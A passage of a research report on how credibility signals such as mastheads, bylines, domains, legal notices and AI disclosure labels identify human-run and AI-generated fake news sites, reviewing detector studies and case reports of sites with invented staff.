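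Even journalists don't all check the same signals. For *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, Hendrik Heuer and Elena Glassman asked 20 American journalists and 23 members of a German state parliament to think aloud while rating three websites each, all of which outside raters had judged unreliable. Eighteen of the journalists and nine of the politicians considered the articles' authors, while four journalists and 20 politicians considered advertising. Fifteen journalists used the site's description of itself, but only three of them remarked that it might not be true or complete.

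Heuer and Glassman then sorted the criteria by how easily a dishonest operator could manipulate them, relying on their own brainstorming rather than a test. They placed self-description, writing style, advertising and design among the easy ones and authors among the hard ones. They call ownership easy to fake in their text but hard to fake in their summary table. Both can be right, because anyone can type a company's name into a footer, but a matching entry in a company register costs money and leaves a record. Similarly, operators of the French sites that Manach tracks have invented journalists at almost no cost, so an author's name is easy to fake, and only independent evidence of a career is hard to fake.

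A dataset should therefore hold two sets of columns, one for claims and one for confirmations. The W3C group moved in that direction. According to Heuer and Glassman, its 2020 review kept signals that an outsider can check, such as the date an archive first saved the site and whether the outlet had won particular awards. The participants in Heuer and Glassman's study used neither of these signals.

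Finding an author elsewhere should count as evidence that the author is real only if the other site has a different operator. Many of the French publishers Manach tracks run dozens of sites, and the same invented author could easily appear on several of them.

### Machine-readable declarations and legal notices

Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that search engines created for describing web pages in code, has properties for news organisations. The "masthead" property links to the page that lists senior editors. The "noBylinesPolicy" property links to a statement of when the outlet publishes articles without authors' names, which would let a program distinguish a deliberate policy from neglect. A program can read these properties easily and doesn't have to guess which page lists the staff. They are still the operator's claims, so the program should follow the link and measure the page. Website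 software often fills in an article's "author" field automatically, so the code may name "admin" where the visible page names nobody. Many small publishers don't know about these properties, so a missing one should count for very little.

A missing legal notice is a stronger warning sign in countries that require one. German law obliges commercial websites to publish an Impressum, a notice identifying who runs them, and sites with journalistic content must also name a person responsible for it. French law requires professional publishers to name a director of publication. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has also required media outlets in the EU to publish their legal names, contact details and influential owners. The United States has no general equivalent.

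Failing to name an owner is stronger evidence that a site is generated where the law requires a notice, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose 30% of generated sites aimed at Germans lack the required notice, compared with 2% of honest German outlets. A missing notice is then 15 times as common among generated sites. Suppose that in the United States 80% of generated sites and 55% of honest outlets don't name an owner. The ratio is only about 1.5, although far more generated sites show the signal. A detector with a single weight for "no owner named" would average these two situations. A weighted sum can't combine the missing notice and the legal requirement by itself, so the researcher can add a column for "no notice where the law requires one".

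Deciding which law applies is hard, because an operator abroad can publish in German from a .com address. A program can go by the site's language and the place it claims to cover. The program may still miss a notice that exists, just as four of the German politicians in Heuer and Glassman's study had trouble finding this information. An operator can also paste in a real company's notice, which only a comparison with the company register would expose.

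### The EU's disclosure rule

A label identifying text as AI-generated would be a more direct signal than any on the checklist, and EU law now requires one in some cases. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it requires anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control to tell readers. It also requires AI system providers to mark output in a form that machines can detect. The law firm CMS notes that systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, so both duties are in force as of early December 2026.

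The Commission's guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, are not binding, and the law firm William Fry notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, routine spelling and grammar corrections are exempt, and organisations can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The trade publication PPC Land warns publishers that they risk fines of 3% of turnover.

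A disclosure is strong evidence that a site uses AI text. Its absence is weak evidence, because a newspaper doesn't need the label if it uses no AI, or if its editors review AI drafts and take responsibility for them. The operators who most interest fact-checkers are also the most likely to ignore the rule. Machine-readable marks have similar limits, since CopyCop runs its own altered copies of an open model and could leave the marks out. The rule could also affect which sites researchers label as AI-generated. A generated site that began to disclose its AI text would no longer meet NewsGuard's criteria, even if its articles stayed the same.

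### How reliably people code the signals

Some of these measurements need human judgement, and people don't always agree. In *A Structured Response to Misinformation*, Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues (2018) tested 16 credibility indicators on 40 widely shared articles about climate science and public health. Six annotators, all journalism students or recent graduates, coded each article after receiving a written guide, and experts in the two subjects rated its credibility.

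Four indicators tracked the experts' ratings: whether the article represented its sources fairly, the results of fact-checks, clickbait titles, and an exaggerated or emotional tone. According to the slides by Zhang and colleagues, the number of advertisements did not track the ratings, although ad placement that annotators judged "aggressive" did seem to separate credible from non-credible articles. One annotator said they were often "indecisive about how to treat certain ambiguities". The team left out all indicators about publishers, authors and images, which excludes the whole checklist.

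Specific features of an article can be harder to judge consistently than the article as a whole. In *Towards Detecting Harmful Agendas in News Articles* (2023), graduate students coded 90 articles for specific features and scored how harmful each article's agenda seemed. Their consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.53 for the features and 0.78 for the overall score, where 1 is perfect and random answers gave less than 0.06. Some of the features, such as sentiment, required interpretation. People should agree more on whether a page gives a Gmail address, but they could easily disagree about what counts as a "traceable person".

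A researcher can measure this by having two people code the same sites independently. Raw agreement flatters them when a signal is rare. Suppose each coder marks 10 of 100 sites as having a false masthead, and they give the same answer for 90 sites. Two people who assigned those marks at random would agree on 82% of sites by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

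A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these coders agree much less than "90%" suggests. The two coders also need to code the same pages. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, three people coded 29 pages on six criteria, giving 174 judgements to compare with the automatic coding. But only one person coded each page, so the comparison can't show how often people would have disagreed with one another. The researchers had also used those judgements to adjust their rules, which makes the agreement between the human and automatic coding look better than it would on new pages.

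### Language models as coders

Asking a language model is much cheaper than hiring human coders. The best-known test of this approach used fact-checkers' own criteria. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, only an outlet's web address and asked it 18 questions, 12 about the outlet's attitude to public figures and political topics and 6 about its factual reliability. They converted the answers into word statistics and trained a classifier to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for 4,192 outlets, keeping a fifth of the data for testing.

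The classifier chose the right one of three factuality levels 80.6% of the time. Always guessing "high" would have scored 57.1%, and asking GPT-3.5 directly for a rating scored 51.0%. The classifier correctly identified 65% of the outlets rated low. The researchers used the fact-checkers' criteria only for political leaning, giving the model Media Bias/Fact Check's definitions of left and right on 16 policy areas. On 2,142 outlets, this raised the accuracy of one classifier from 88.1% to 93.5%. None of the questions asked the model to look for a masthead or check an address. The model relied on what its training data contained about each outlet, and the method did worse on less popular and non-American outlets.

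That weakness is serious for generated sites, which are often new and obscure. Eldifrawi and colleagues adapted the method to five factuality levels and tested it on their 300 sites. It was right 84.9% of the time, but most of the errors fell on 30 sites that had appeared after the release of the models they tested. They also asked GPT-5.5, a much newer model, to rate those 30 sites and 30 known sites with recent articles from memory. It chose the right one of three credibility levels 55.7% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Their own article-based system was right for 92%. Its judgements of bias, propaganda, misleading titles and factuality also had correlations of between 0.82 and 0.96 with those of three human annotators. So models are far better at coding material they are given than at recalling facts about sites that barely appear in their training data.

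A model can detect a signal only if the text it is given contains that signal. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 outlets and compared their verdicts with NewsGuard's. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, but GPT-4o mini also called 33% of the reliable ones unreliable. Loru and colleagues suggest that qualities such as transparency and correction policies may not be visible on a homepage. The models also marked down reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets, which suggests that the politics of the headlines partly influenced their verdicts. When such a model gives "transparency" as a reason for trusting an outlet, its input may not have included a staff page.

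In a safer design, the model receives the full visible text of the staff, contact and article pages and only copies out each name, job title and address exactly as printed. An ordinary program then checks that the copied words occur on the page, which catches invented answers. A separate step looks the names up in registers and other outlets' archives. A model with web search could do that step too, but it needs a list of sources it may count as independent, because NPR found that ChatGPT had cited sites posing as local news. Before running this on thousands of sites, the researcher should have two people code a few hundred of them by hand, including sites too new to be in any model's training data, and report the kappa between the model and each person alongside the kappa between the two people.

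## How well site signals identify human-run fake sites

Between 2018 and 2025, several teams of computer scientists trained detectors to identify fake news sites from properties of the whole site. In all but the most recent study, the fake sites came from lists that predate ChatGPT, so people wrote or copied the articles. On sites the researchers had gathered in advance, the best detectors reached an AUC above 0.95. But when one team ran its detector on new sites for five days, only about one flag in twenty was correct. Most of the detectors relied on technical properties that a reader can't see, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well the checklist works.

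### Web addresses and outside reputation

*Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test of how much a web address reveals about a news outlet. The study used 1,066 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for factuality: 256 low, 268 mixed and 542 high. For each outlet, the researchers collected a sample of articles, the Wikipedia page, the Twitter account, the traffic rank and the web address. They trained a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the boundary that best separates groups of examples. They divided the outlets into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Several later studies also use this procedure, called five-fold cross-validation.

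The team borrowed its twelve address features, including length, digits, hyphens and endings such as .gov or .co, from software that detects phishing sites. On their own, these features placed 53.3% of the outlets at the correct level out of three, compared with 50.8% for always guessing "high". Checking only whether an outlet has a Wikipedia page scored 59.1%. The text of the articles scored 64.4%, and all the features together scored 65.5%. Still, removing the address features from the full system lowered its score by about two percentage points, as much as removing the Wikipedia information did.

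None of the twelve features compares an address with those of real outlets, so this was a weak test of the impostor domain. Another feature came closer, for which the program searched for each outlet's Twitter account and checked whether the account linked back to the same address. A search for abcnews.com.co might return the real ABC News account, which links to a different site. The two columns recording this check scored 54.6% by themselves.

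The Wikipedia feature resembles lateral reading, because people outside the outlet decide whether it gets a page. It also measures how well known an outlet is. Only 64% of the outlets had a page, and a volunteer-run town paper would probably lack one.

### Page layout, bylines and advertisements

In *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages*, Castelo, Almeida and colleagues (2019) wanted a detector that would not go out of date when the news changed, so they ignored each page's topic and measured its writing style and code. The style features covered parts of speech, emotional vocabulary and readability. The code features recorded whether the page named an author and how many advertisements, links, images and other elements it contained.

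Their main collection held 14,240 political news pages from 2013 to 2018. It included 7,136 pages from 79 unreliable sites listed by PolitiFact, BuzzFeed or OpenSources, a project that labelled the credibility of news-like sites. The other 7,104 came from 58 reliable sites, which the team chose from the most visited news sites. They labelled each page according to its site. With the code features alone, the detector classified 71% of pages correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. With style and code features together, it reached 83%, compared with 76% for an earlier detector that relied heavily on the words in the article. A step that removed uninformative features kept both the author and advertisement features. But the results cover the code features only as a group, so the byline's contribution is unknown.

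The 83% may also be too high. The collection has about 104 pages per site, and Castelo and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation on pages without saying whether they kept each site's pages in the same fold. If they split the pages at random, each test page would have had about 83 pages from its own site in the training data. Pages on one site share a template, so a detector could learn that a particular number of links and images means a particular fake site. It would then do well on that site's other pages and badly on a site it had not seen. Nakov, Sencar and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* that text models can similarly learn to recognise the source instead of judging how factual it is.

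In a second experiment, the researchers trained each detector on one year's pages at a time and tested it on the other five years. The new detector beat the word-based one every time, so it handled changing topics better. But the researchers had sampled 32 pages per site for each available year, which put many sites in both the training and test data.

The hardest test was to train a detector on one of two smaller collections and test it on the other. One collection covers celebrities and the other the 2016 US election, and they probably come from different sites. A detector trained and tested on election articles was right 86% of the time, but one trained on celebrity articles was right only 70% of the time on the same election articles. Accuracy on celebrity articles fell from 78% to 63% when the detector was trained on election articles instead.

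### Registration, certificates and hosting

An operator has to register a domain and rent a server before publishing anything, so a detector that used these records could in principle flag a site before its first article. TechRadar's *New academic tool used to identify fake news domain names* describes a project by Anil Doshi, Sharat Raghavan and William Schmidt that uses registration data. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (Hounsel, Holland and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough published test.

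They combined lists from fact-checkers, news outlets and academics, and kept only the sites that posed as news outlets covering politics and current events. This left 758 disinformation sites, of which 575 had gone offline, turned into parking pages or changed hands. They reconstructed the old records of 368 of these from web archives and registration databases, for a final set of 551. For comparison, they gathered 553 authentic news sites and 555 sites unrelated to news. About half of the news sites came from a directory of local newspapers, broadcasters and magazines, and they left out the 100 most popular sites, so ordinary newsrooms were better represented than in Castelo and colleagues' collection.

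The 33 features fall into three groups:

- Eighteen describe the domain, including its length, its age, the company that registered it, and whether the owner uses a service that hides their identity.
- Nine describe the TLS certificate, the file that lets a browser check that it has reached the right site and encrypt the connection.
- Six describe the hosting, including the network the site runs on and whether it uses WordPress, a common publishing program.

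Hounsel and colleagues trained a random forest, a model in which many decision trees each classify a site through a series of simple tests and then vote. It reached an AUC of 0.95 in separating disinformation sites from the other two groups together. The domain features contributed most to its performance, and the certificate features added little. Disinformation sites more often used cheap, consumer-oriented registrars such as Namecheap, while authentic outlets tended to have old registrations with distant expiry dates. The server's country was of little use because most sites in all three groups were in the United States.

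### Page size, traffic and requests to other companies

*FNDaaS* ("Fake News Detection-as-a-Service"; Papadopoulos and Markatos, 2022) started from 637 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated as fake and 1,183 that it had rated as real. A program visited each home page once and gathered the history of the site's domain and server from outside databases, which produced 187 features. An automatic procedure repeatedly discarded the least useful features until 35 remained, including the domain's age, the size of the page and its images, the number of sites sharing the same analytics account, and many page-load timings.

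A random forest using the 35 features had an AUC of 0.967. The paper gives error rates averaged over both classes, but those averages and the class sizes imply that the detector missed about 12% of the fake sites and wrongly flagged about 7% of the real ones. A faster in-browser version left out the eight features about domains and servers, and its AUC fell to 0.867. By the same calculation, it wrongly flagged about 5% of real sites but missed about 43% of fake ones.

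Traffic data gave an even higher score. *The Rise and Fall of Fake News sites* (Chalkiadakis, Kornilakis and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.976 on 239 fake and 278 real sites, using 14 traffic features such as total visits and the share of visitors who arrive from search engines. However, the real sites were the most popular news sites on the web. The median real site had 9 million visits and the median fake one 349,000, so a detector could do well just by separating large sites from small ones.

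They partly checked for this by testing only sites among the 10,000 most visited on the web. The AUC fell to 0.925, and the averaged false positive rate rose from 0.059 to 0.378. Most sites in that group were real, so the averaged rate mainly reflects fake sites that passed as real, which implies that the detector missed more than a third of the fake sites.

The largest and most recent study is Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel's *Probing the third-party infrastructure of digital news on the Web* (2025), which looked at the requests a page sends to other companies for advertisements, analytics, fonts and so on. One request often triggers others, so the requests form a tree. Every day for seven months in 2024, the study crawled 5,478 sites rated by NewsGuard and recorded the shape of each tree, such as its depth and the number of companies in it. It also tracked how these values changed from day to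 day.

Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel put all records of a given site in either the training or the test data. Their best model, on 4,660 sites, had an AUC of 0.81 and classified 72% of records correctly. It caught 67% of the untrustworthy records and wrongly flagged 23% of the trustworthy ones. Its precision was 74%, but on data balanced to contain equal numbers of trustworthy and untrustworthy records. The actual collection had 976 untrustworthy sites and 3,684 trustworthy ones, and with that mix the same error rates would give a precision of about 44%.

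The median trustworthy site contacted 25 outside companies, while the median untrustworthy site contacted 11. Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel point out that this contradicts a 2022 study by Catherine Han and colleagues, which found that misinformation sites depend more on such companies. Both results could be right, because the two teams studied different collections of sites, but a detector that learned from one collection which kind of site contacts more companies could make systematic mistakes on the other. Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel's collection is the only one recent enough to include many generated sites.

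### Trials on new sites

Hounsel and colleagues tested their detector on a live stream of newly registered domains, new certificates, and links posted on Twitter and Reddit. It classified 1,326,151 websites in five days. The team then hand-labelled 300 sites that had appeared on Twitter, 100 from each of the three classes the detector had assigned. Precision on the disinformation class was 0.05, so about five of the 100 flagged sites were actually disinformation. Two of the disinformation sites they discovered had never appeared in a public report.

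With a sample of 100, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The sample also doesn't measure how many disinformation sites the detector missed. Hounsel and colleagues nevertheless considered the precision good enough for use, since a person could discard the false alarms quickly. Whether that is practical depends on how many sites the detector flags. If it had flagged just 1% of the stream, reviewers would have had to check more than 13,000 sites in five days to find about 660 disinformation sites.

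Chen and Freire (2020), in *Proactive Discovery of Fake News Domains from Real-Time Social Media Feeds*, did a similar trial with Castelo and colleagues' detector. They removed the emotional-vocabulary features, which needed manual work, and discarded very short and very long pages. The improved version had an AUC of 0.97 on the original 137 sites. They then collected tweets about the impeachment of Donald Trump for 24 hours in October 2019 and searched the posters' earlier tweets, which turned up 4,042 domains. Like Araujo and colleagues, they could use the overlap between the people who shared two sites to choose which sites to examine.

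The results depend heavily on how unrated and Mixed sites are counted. Chen and Freire defined "partial precision" as the share of flagged sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated Mixed or worse. It ranged from 0.12 with the most lenient settings to 0.29 with the strictest, which found only 19% of the sites with such ratings. This measure is too pessimistic because it counts every unrated site as a mistake. Among flagged sites that did have a rating, 76% were Mixed or worse, but that figure is generous because 45% were Mixed and only 31% were Low or Very Low.

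Chen and Freire also manually checked the 20 highest-scoring unrated sites. They judged six to be low in factuality, six mixed and two good. Four were not news sites, and they could not decide about the other two. Two of the 20, nycpost.pro and politicodailynews.com, had addresses resembling those of well-known outlets, although the detector did not use addresses.

Papadopoulos and Markatos tried FNDaaS on 100 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had newly rated in November 2022. They report an accuracy of 77% to 92%, but these figures cover only half of the sites:

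| What the detector predicted | Sites | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, with probability above 0.5 | 19 | 14 |
| Real, but with probability below 0.6 | 7 | 6, if counted as fake |
| Real, with probability above 0.9 | 24 | 22 |
| Real, with probability from 0.6 to 0.9 | 50 | Not reported |

The 77% (20 out of 26) comes from adding the first two rows, which counts seven sites that the detector had classified as real as if it had flagged them. Accuracy on the other 50 sites, where the detector was less sure, could be much lower. Some of the correct flags also belonged to a group of sites with similar designs and names, each combining a US state with "catholictribune.com". Catching several near-copies is weaker evidence than catching the same number of unrelated sites.

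### Why the detectors did worse

Hounsel and colleagues suggest three causes for the fall in their results. The first is that disinformation sites are rare on the real web but made up a third of the collection. A hypothetical detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of about 82% on the collection. Its precision would fall to about 5% on a live stream where 0.6% of the sites were disinformation. Rarity alone could therefore explain the fall, even if their detector told sites apart as well as before.

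The second cause is age, because operators change their habits and fake sites do not last long. Chalkiadakis and colleagues checked archived copies of the fake sites on their list and found that the median site had published news for only two years. By the time a researcher has a list, many of the sites on it have gone, and new ones may use other registrars, hosts and themes. The team also read the domain names in their training data and drew up a list of 163 words for finding new domains that might be news sites. The list includes "maga" and "patriot" alongside "herald" and "tribune", so it partly reflects American politics in the years when the fact-checkers compiled their lists.

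The third possible cause is a flaw in the training data. Only about 34% of the disinformation sites were still live, while all the news sites were, so the detector could have learned to recognise abandoned or archived sites. Whether a certificate had expired ranked tenth among the 33 features, and abandoned sites are likely to have expired certificates. But the two most direct signs of a dead site, a domain that leads nowhere and a site that returns no page, ranked 32nd and 33rd. Hounsel and colleagues left the obvious test, training only on live sites, to future work.

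FNDaaS may have a similar flaw. Papadopoulos and Markatos report a median domain age of 0 days for fake sites and 6,197 days for real ones, and present this as evidence that fake sites are very young. But the same fake sites had kept their current server address for a median of 815.5 days, which is impossible for a domain registered that day. Most likely, the program stored a zero when it failed to find a registration date. The detector would then have learned to treat a failed lookup as a sign of a fake site, so it might miss a new fake site whose registration date was easy to find and flag an honest outlet whose date was not.

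The choice of honest sites also matters. Castelo and colleagues, Chen and Freire, and Chalkiadakis and colleagues all chose theirs from the most visited news sites. Chen and Freire acknowledged the risk of wrongly flagging other honest sites, citing Saamana, a regional Indian news site that they considered trustworthy but that had a shabby design because of its low budget. Their detector treats simple design as a sign of fake news, so it would tend to flag such a site.

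One operator often runs several sites. Chalkiadakis and colleagues found that newslo.com, religionlo.com, politicalo.com, politicops.com and politicot.com had carried exactly the same content. Three impostors, usatoday.com.co, washingtonpost.com.co and drudgereport.com.co, also had matching content in July 2015. If a random split puts three of the first five sites in the training data and two in the test data, the detector is effectively tested on sites it was trained on. None of the teams describes keeping each operator's sites on the same side of the split.

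These problems may explain why the highest scores came from small collections. The AUC was 0.97 with 137 sites and 0.976 with 517, but 0.81 with 4,660. Part of the gap must exist because the studies used different signals. But Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel found that their model got worse when they trained it on fewer sites, so a small collection should ordinarily be a disadvantage.

### What the top-ranked features suggest

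The most important feature in Hounsel and colleagues' detector was whether the domain contained a word associated with news, such as "herald" or "chronicle". This is only weak support for the fact-checkers' advice to look closely at the address, because authentic news sites use these words too. According to the team, the words helped to separate both fake and authentic news sites from sites unrelated to news. A detector that relied on them alone could not tell the Boston Tribune, a hoax site, from the Chicago Tribune.

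The ranking measures how much each feature helps to sort sites into all three classes, so a feature can come first without separating fake news from real news at all. This also affects the AUC of 0.95, which compares disinformation sites with a roughly equal mixture of news sites and other sites. An AUC against a mixture is the average of the AUCs against each part, weighted by size. If the detector separated disinformation perfectly from the non-news sites, its AUC against real news sites alone would be only about 0.90:

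(0.90 × 553 + 1.00 × 555) / 1,108 = 0.95

If it separated them slightly less than perfectly, the figure for real news would be slightly higher. The team did not report this comparison, which would matter most to a fact-checker.

The rest of the ranking doesn't clearly describe fake sites. The second feature was the number of domains covered by the site's certificate. News groups often cover all their subsidiaries with one certificate, but some disinformation sites also had high numbers because their cheap hosting companies used shared certificates. The third was the length of the domain name, and the fourth to sixth concerned WordPress and the hosting network. Hounsel and colleagues describe a domain's lifespan as one of the most predictive features, but it ranks 22nd in their table.

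Across the studies, many of the useful features seem to reflect a site's money and professional staff. In the FNDaaS collection, the median home page was 2.31 megabytes for real sites and 1.03 for fake ones, and the real sites' code was more elaborate. Chen and Freire's strongest signs of real news included modern graphics code and more complex sentences, while old-fashioned formatting for italics and line breaks pointed towards fake news. Trustworthy sites in the 2025 study loaded more material from advertising and analytics companies. Nakov and colleagues consider such differences plausible because outlets vary in their access to technical staff.

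A detector that has learned to recognise a small budget will flag poor but honest outlets and miss well-funded fake sites, such as those backed by a government.

### Which checklist signs the studies tested

Of the five signs on the checklist, only the missing byline had anything close to a direct test.

| Sign | Nearest measurement | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor domain | Length, digits, hyphens, ending and news words in the address; whether the outlet's Twitter account links back to it | Whether the address imitates a particular real outlet |
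| Missing masthead | Whether the domain's registered owner uses a privacy service | Whether the site names any staff |
| Absent byline | Whether the page names an author | Whether the author exists |
| Recycled images | The number and size of images | Whether the images appear elsewhere |
| Missing contact details | Whether the outlet's Twitter profile gives a location | The site's own contact page |

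Two of the signs that fact-checkers added in later lists did better. One of them, private registration, ranked ninth of the 33 features in Hounsel and colleagues' detector, although the ranking doesn't show how much more common it was among disinformation sites.

The evidence on heavy advertising is mixed. Castelo and colleagues observed more advertisements on fake news pages. Chalkiadakis and colleagues found code from DoubleClick, Google's advertising service, on fewer than 6% of their fake sites and more than 27% of their real ones. Both findings can be true if fake sites use other advertising companies and put more advertisements on each page. In that case, a program that only checks whether a site uses a well-known advertising service would draw the wrong conclusion.

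The AUCs of 0.95 and above are therefore not a baseline for the checklist, even on human-run fake sites. To get a baseline, a researcher would have to check the same sites for staff pages, traceable authors, copied portraits and working contact details, train a detector on those signals alone, and test it on sites whose operators were not in the training data.

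## Which signals generated sites show

No published study appears to have counted mastheads, bylines, copied pictures and contact details across a large sample of generated news sites. Most of the evidence is case reports by journalists, NewsGuard, and companies that sell security or advertising services. The DeGenTWeb study by He and Govindan is much larger, but they didn't count staff pages, bylines or contact details, and most of the machine-written sites they found aren't news sites.

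Case reports are biased in two ways. Some sites came to light because their operators were careless. WORLD's *Chatbot news network* mentions countylocalnews.com, which ran a chatbot's refusal to write a story as the headline. An operator who doesn't read the headlines probably neglects the staff page too. Journalists also choose cases that make a good story, such as a site with an invented NASA engineer rather than one with no names on it. The cases can't show how common each signal is, but they do show what operators can do and which checks their sites would pass.

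### Web addresses

Many generated sites don't imitate a particular outlet. NewsGuard gives Times Business News and Business Post as typical names, and WORLD adds Biz Breaking News and Daily Business Post. Such sites should not show the impostor signal, but a program could easily flag them as impostors because real outlets have generic names too. Ireland has a newspaper called the Business Post. A generated site called "News 24", which falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel a Super Bowl sponsorship, has almost the same name as News24, a large South African outlet.

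Other operators imitate famous brands. DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* (2025) describes a network of more than 200 mostly AI-generated sites, which the company named Synthetic Echo. Their addresses included nbcsportz.com, cbsnewz.com, espn24.co.uk and bbcsportss.co.uk. A comparison with real addresses would easily catch nbcsportz.com and cbsnewz.com, each one letter away from the name it imitates. It might miss bbcsportss.co.uk, because the BBC publishes its sports pages under its main address, so a list of outlets may not include "bbcsport".

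DoubleVerify thinks the operators chose these names to mislead companies that buy and sell advertising. If so, the name only has to look like the brand's in a list of places to advertise, and the pages don't have to resemble the brand's at all. One of the sites, nbcsportz.com, rewrote articles from Bleacher Report, a different sports outlet.

Splitting a site's address into its name and ending helps with abcnews.com.co, but it can also hide an imitation. Techdirt's *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (2026) discusses a site called News-USA Today, whose address is news-usa.today. A program that removes ".today" is left with "news-usa", which no longer contains the name of USA Today. The program should compare the whole address as well as the shortened one.

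The Russian network Storm-1516 gives some of its sites invented names and others names that imitate real outlets. NewsGuard says that the 358 sites it has linked to the network look like local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Euronews (2025) reports that 141 of at least 200 sites registered between January and September 2025 posed as French outlets. Recorded Future describes most of the network's new sites as fictional media, but also found some that impersonated media brands in France, Canada and Armenia. Checking a site's address might catch the impersonations but would miss the invented newspapers.

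The hardest case is a site that takes over a real outlet's address. The Ashland Daily Tidings, an Oregon newspaper founded in 1876, closed in 2023. *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism* (Haas, 2024) reports that its web domain became inactive and a new website appeared under the old name, with articles that closely followed other outlets' reporting. If the reference list still included the Tidings, a program would find an exact match and treat the new site as the real newspaper. The list therefore needs closing dates as well as names.

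### Staff pages and bylines

The South Florida Standard listed a fictitious editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), which republishes an investigation by the Florida Trib, found that AI had produced Delgado, the other staff, their portraits and their biographies. The site's articles were real outlets' stories that a model had reworded. The site would have passed checks for missing staff and missing bylines.

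The Standard published about three stories a day, which a small newsroom could manage, so its output would not have exposed it either. Counting articles per author works against National Today, which publishes hundreds of articles a day, but not against a site that keeps a believable pace. Looking up the staff elsewhere would have worked better, because most of them had no professional history outside the site, and their few social media profiles dated from early 2026 and had no posts or followers.

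Even a search for other mentions of the author could have misled a checker. Drew Chapin, the founder of an online reputation firm, acknowledged running the Standard and said it was one of 17 similar sites. Some of the sites' supposed reporters had personal websites that named them as staff. A program that only looked for a second mention of the author would have counted those websites, but they carried markers linking them to Chapin's firm and so weren't independent evidence. At least nine reporters on three of the sites shared their names with people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy, so a search would have found real people who weren't journalists. The site's administrators said a model had generated the names at random and that any matches were coincidental.

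Recorded Future (2024) found more than 1,000 distinct author profiles on 120 new websites run by CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516. This is the closest thing to a count of invented authors, and it works out to about eight per site, more than many honest local papers employ. It covers only one network in mid-2024, so it doesn't show what other operators do.

Among machine-written sites in general, He and Govindan found 18 that collected advertising revenue through the same account. The sites covered recipes, homes and similar subjects, and each credited all its articles to one fictitious author with an AI-generated avatar and a generic biography. Together they had more than 290,000 posts. The smallest had 8,358, which would take a person writing two posts a day more than 11 years. A check on output would flag these sites, but a check for bylines would not. The opposite would be true of a fake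 newspaper that publishes three stories a day under several names.

Invented authors appear on several other kinds of site:

- Hoodline covers 25 American cities with AI-generated articles under invented names. According to the Miami New Times, it reportedly began with made-up biographies and portraits and later removed them, leaving only the names.
- Space Daily, an established site about space, published under the name of an invented NASA engineer after Brown Brothers Media bought it, as Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reports.
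- Canadian HR Reporter's *‘AI correspondents’* (2026) describes a news website with three AI journalists, one of whom posed as an Inuk reporter covering Nunavut.
- The articles on harmonyhustle.com, a site about technology and self-help, appeared under profiles with names like "Alex" and "Tom", according to WORLD. A program that requires a full name would mark these bylines absent.

Some operators use real people's names or pictures instead. The revived Ashland Daily Tidings listed eight writers. Haas traced two of them to the Daily Mail in London and found that two others had worked as journalists in southern Oregon. Another, Joe Minihane, was a British writer who had visited Oregon once, on holiday. The ten stories published under his name in one month would have required more than 1,200 miles of travel. The three journalists who answered Haas's questions hadn't known the site was using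 their names or pictures.

Stolen names can pass checks that catch invented ones. The previous advice was to require a second match for an author, such as the same subject or region, because a search for a common name almost always finds somebody. The two journalists who had worked in southern Oregon would meet that requirement, so a program would mark their bylines as confirmed. Only the journalists themselves, or a current employer, could show that the bylines were false. Storm-1516 has also used stolen names, for political purposes. The Record's *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation* describes how it put real reporters' names and photographs on false articles in a campaign aimed at France, Armenia, Germany, Moldova and Norway.

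By NewsGuard's criteria, 39% of Pennsylvania's news sites fail to properly identify who is in charge. If fewer than 39% of generated sites lacked a named editor, a missing masthead would be evidence that a site was honest. Nobody knows the true percentage for generated sites, but inventing an editor takes so little effort that it could easily be below 39%.

The articles also quote invented people. Techdirt lists five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, whom News-USA Today quoted within two months. The fact-checkers' checklist doesn't cover invented sources, but a program can test them more easily than bylines, because an author might be an unknown freelancer, while an organisation should know its own experts. Staff lists leave some people out, especially former employees, so one missing name proves little, but five from the same organisation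 are much harder to explain.

### Pictures

The kind of search that exposed Jimmy Rustling's portrait would have found nothing for the South Florida Standard's AI-generated staff portraits, but it would also find nothing for a real reporter who had never put a photograph online.

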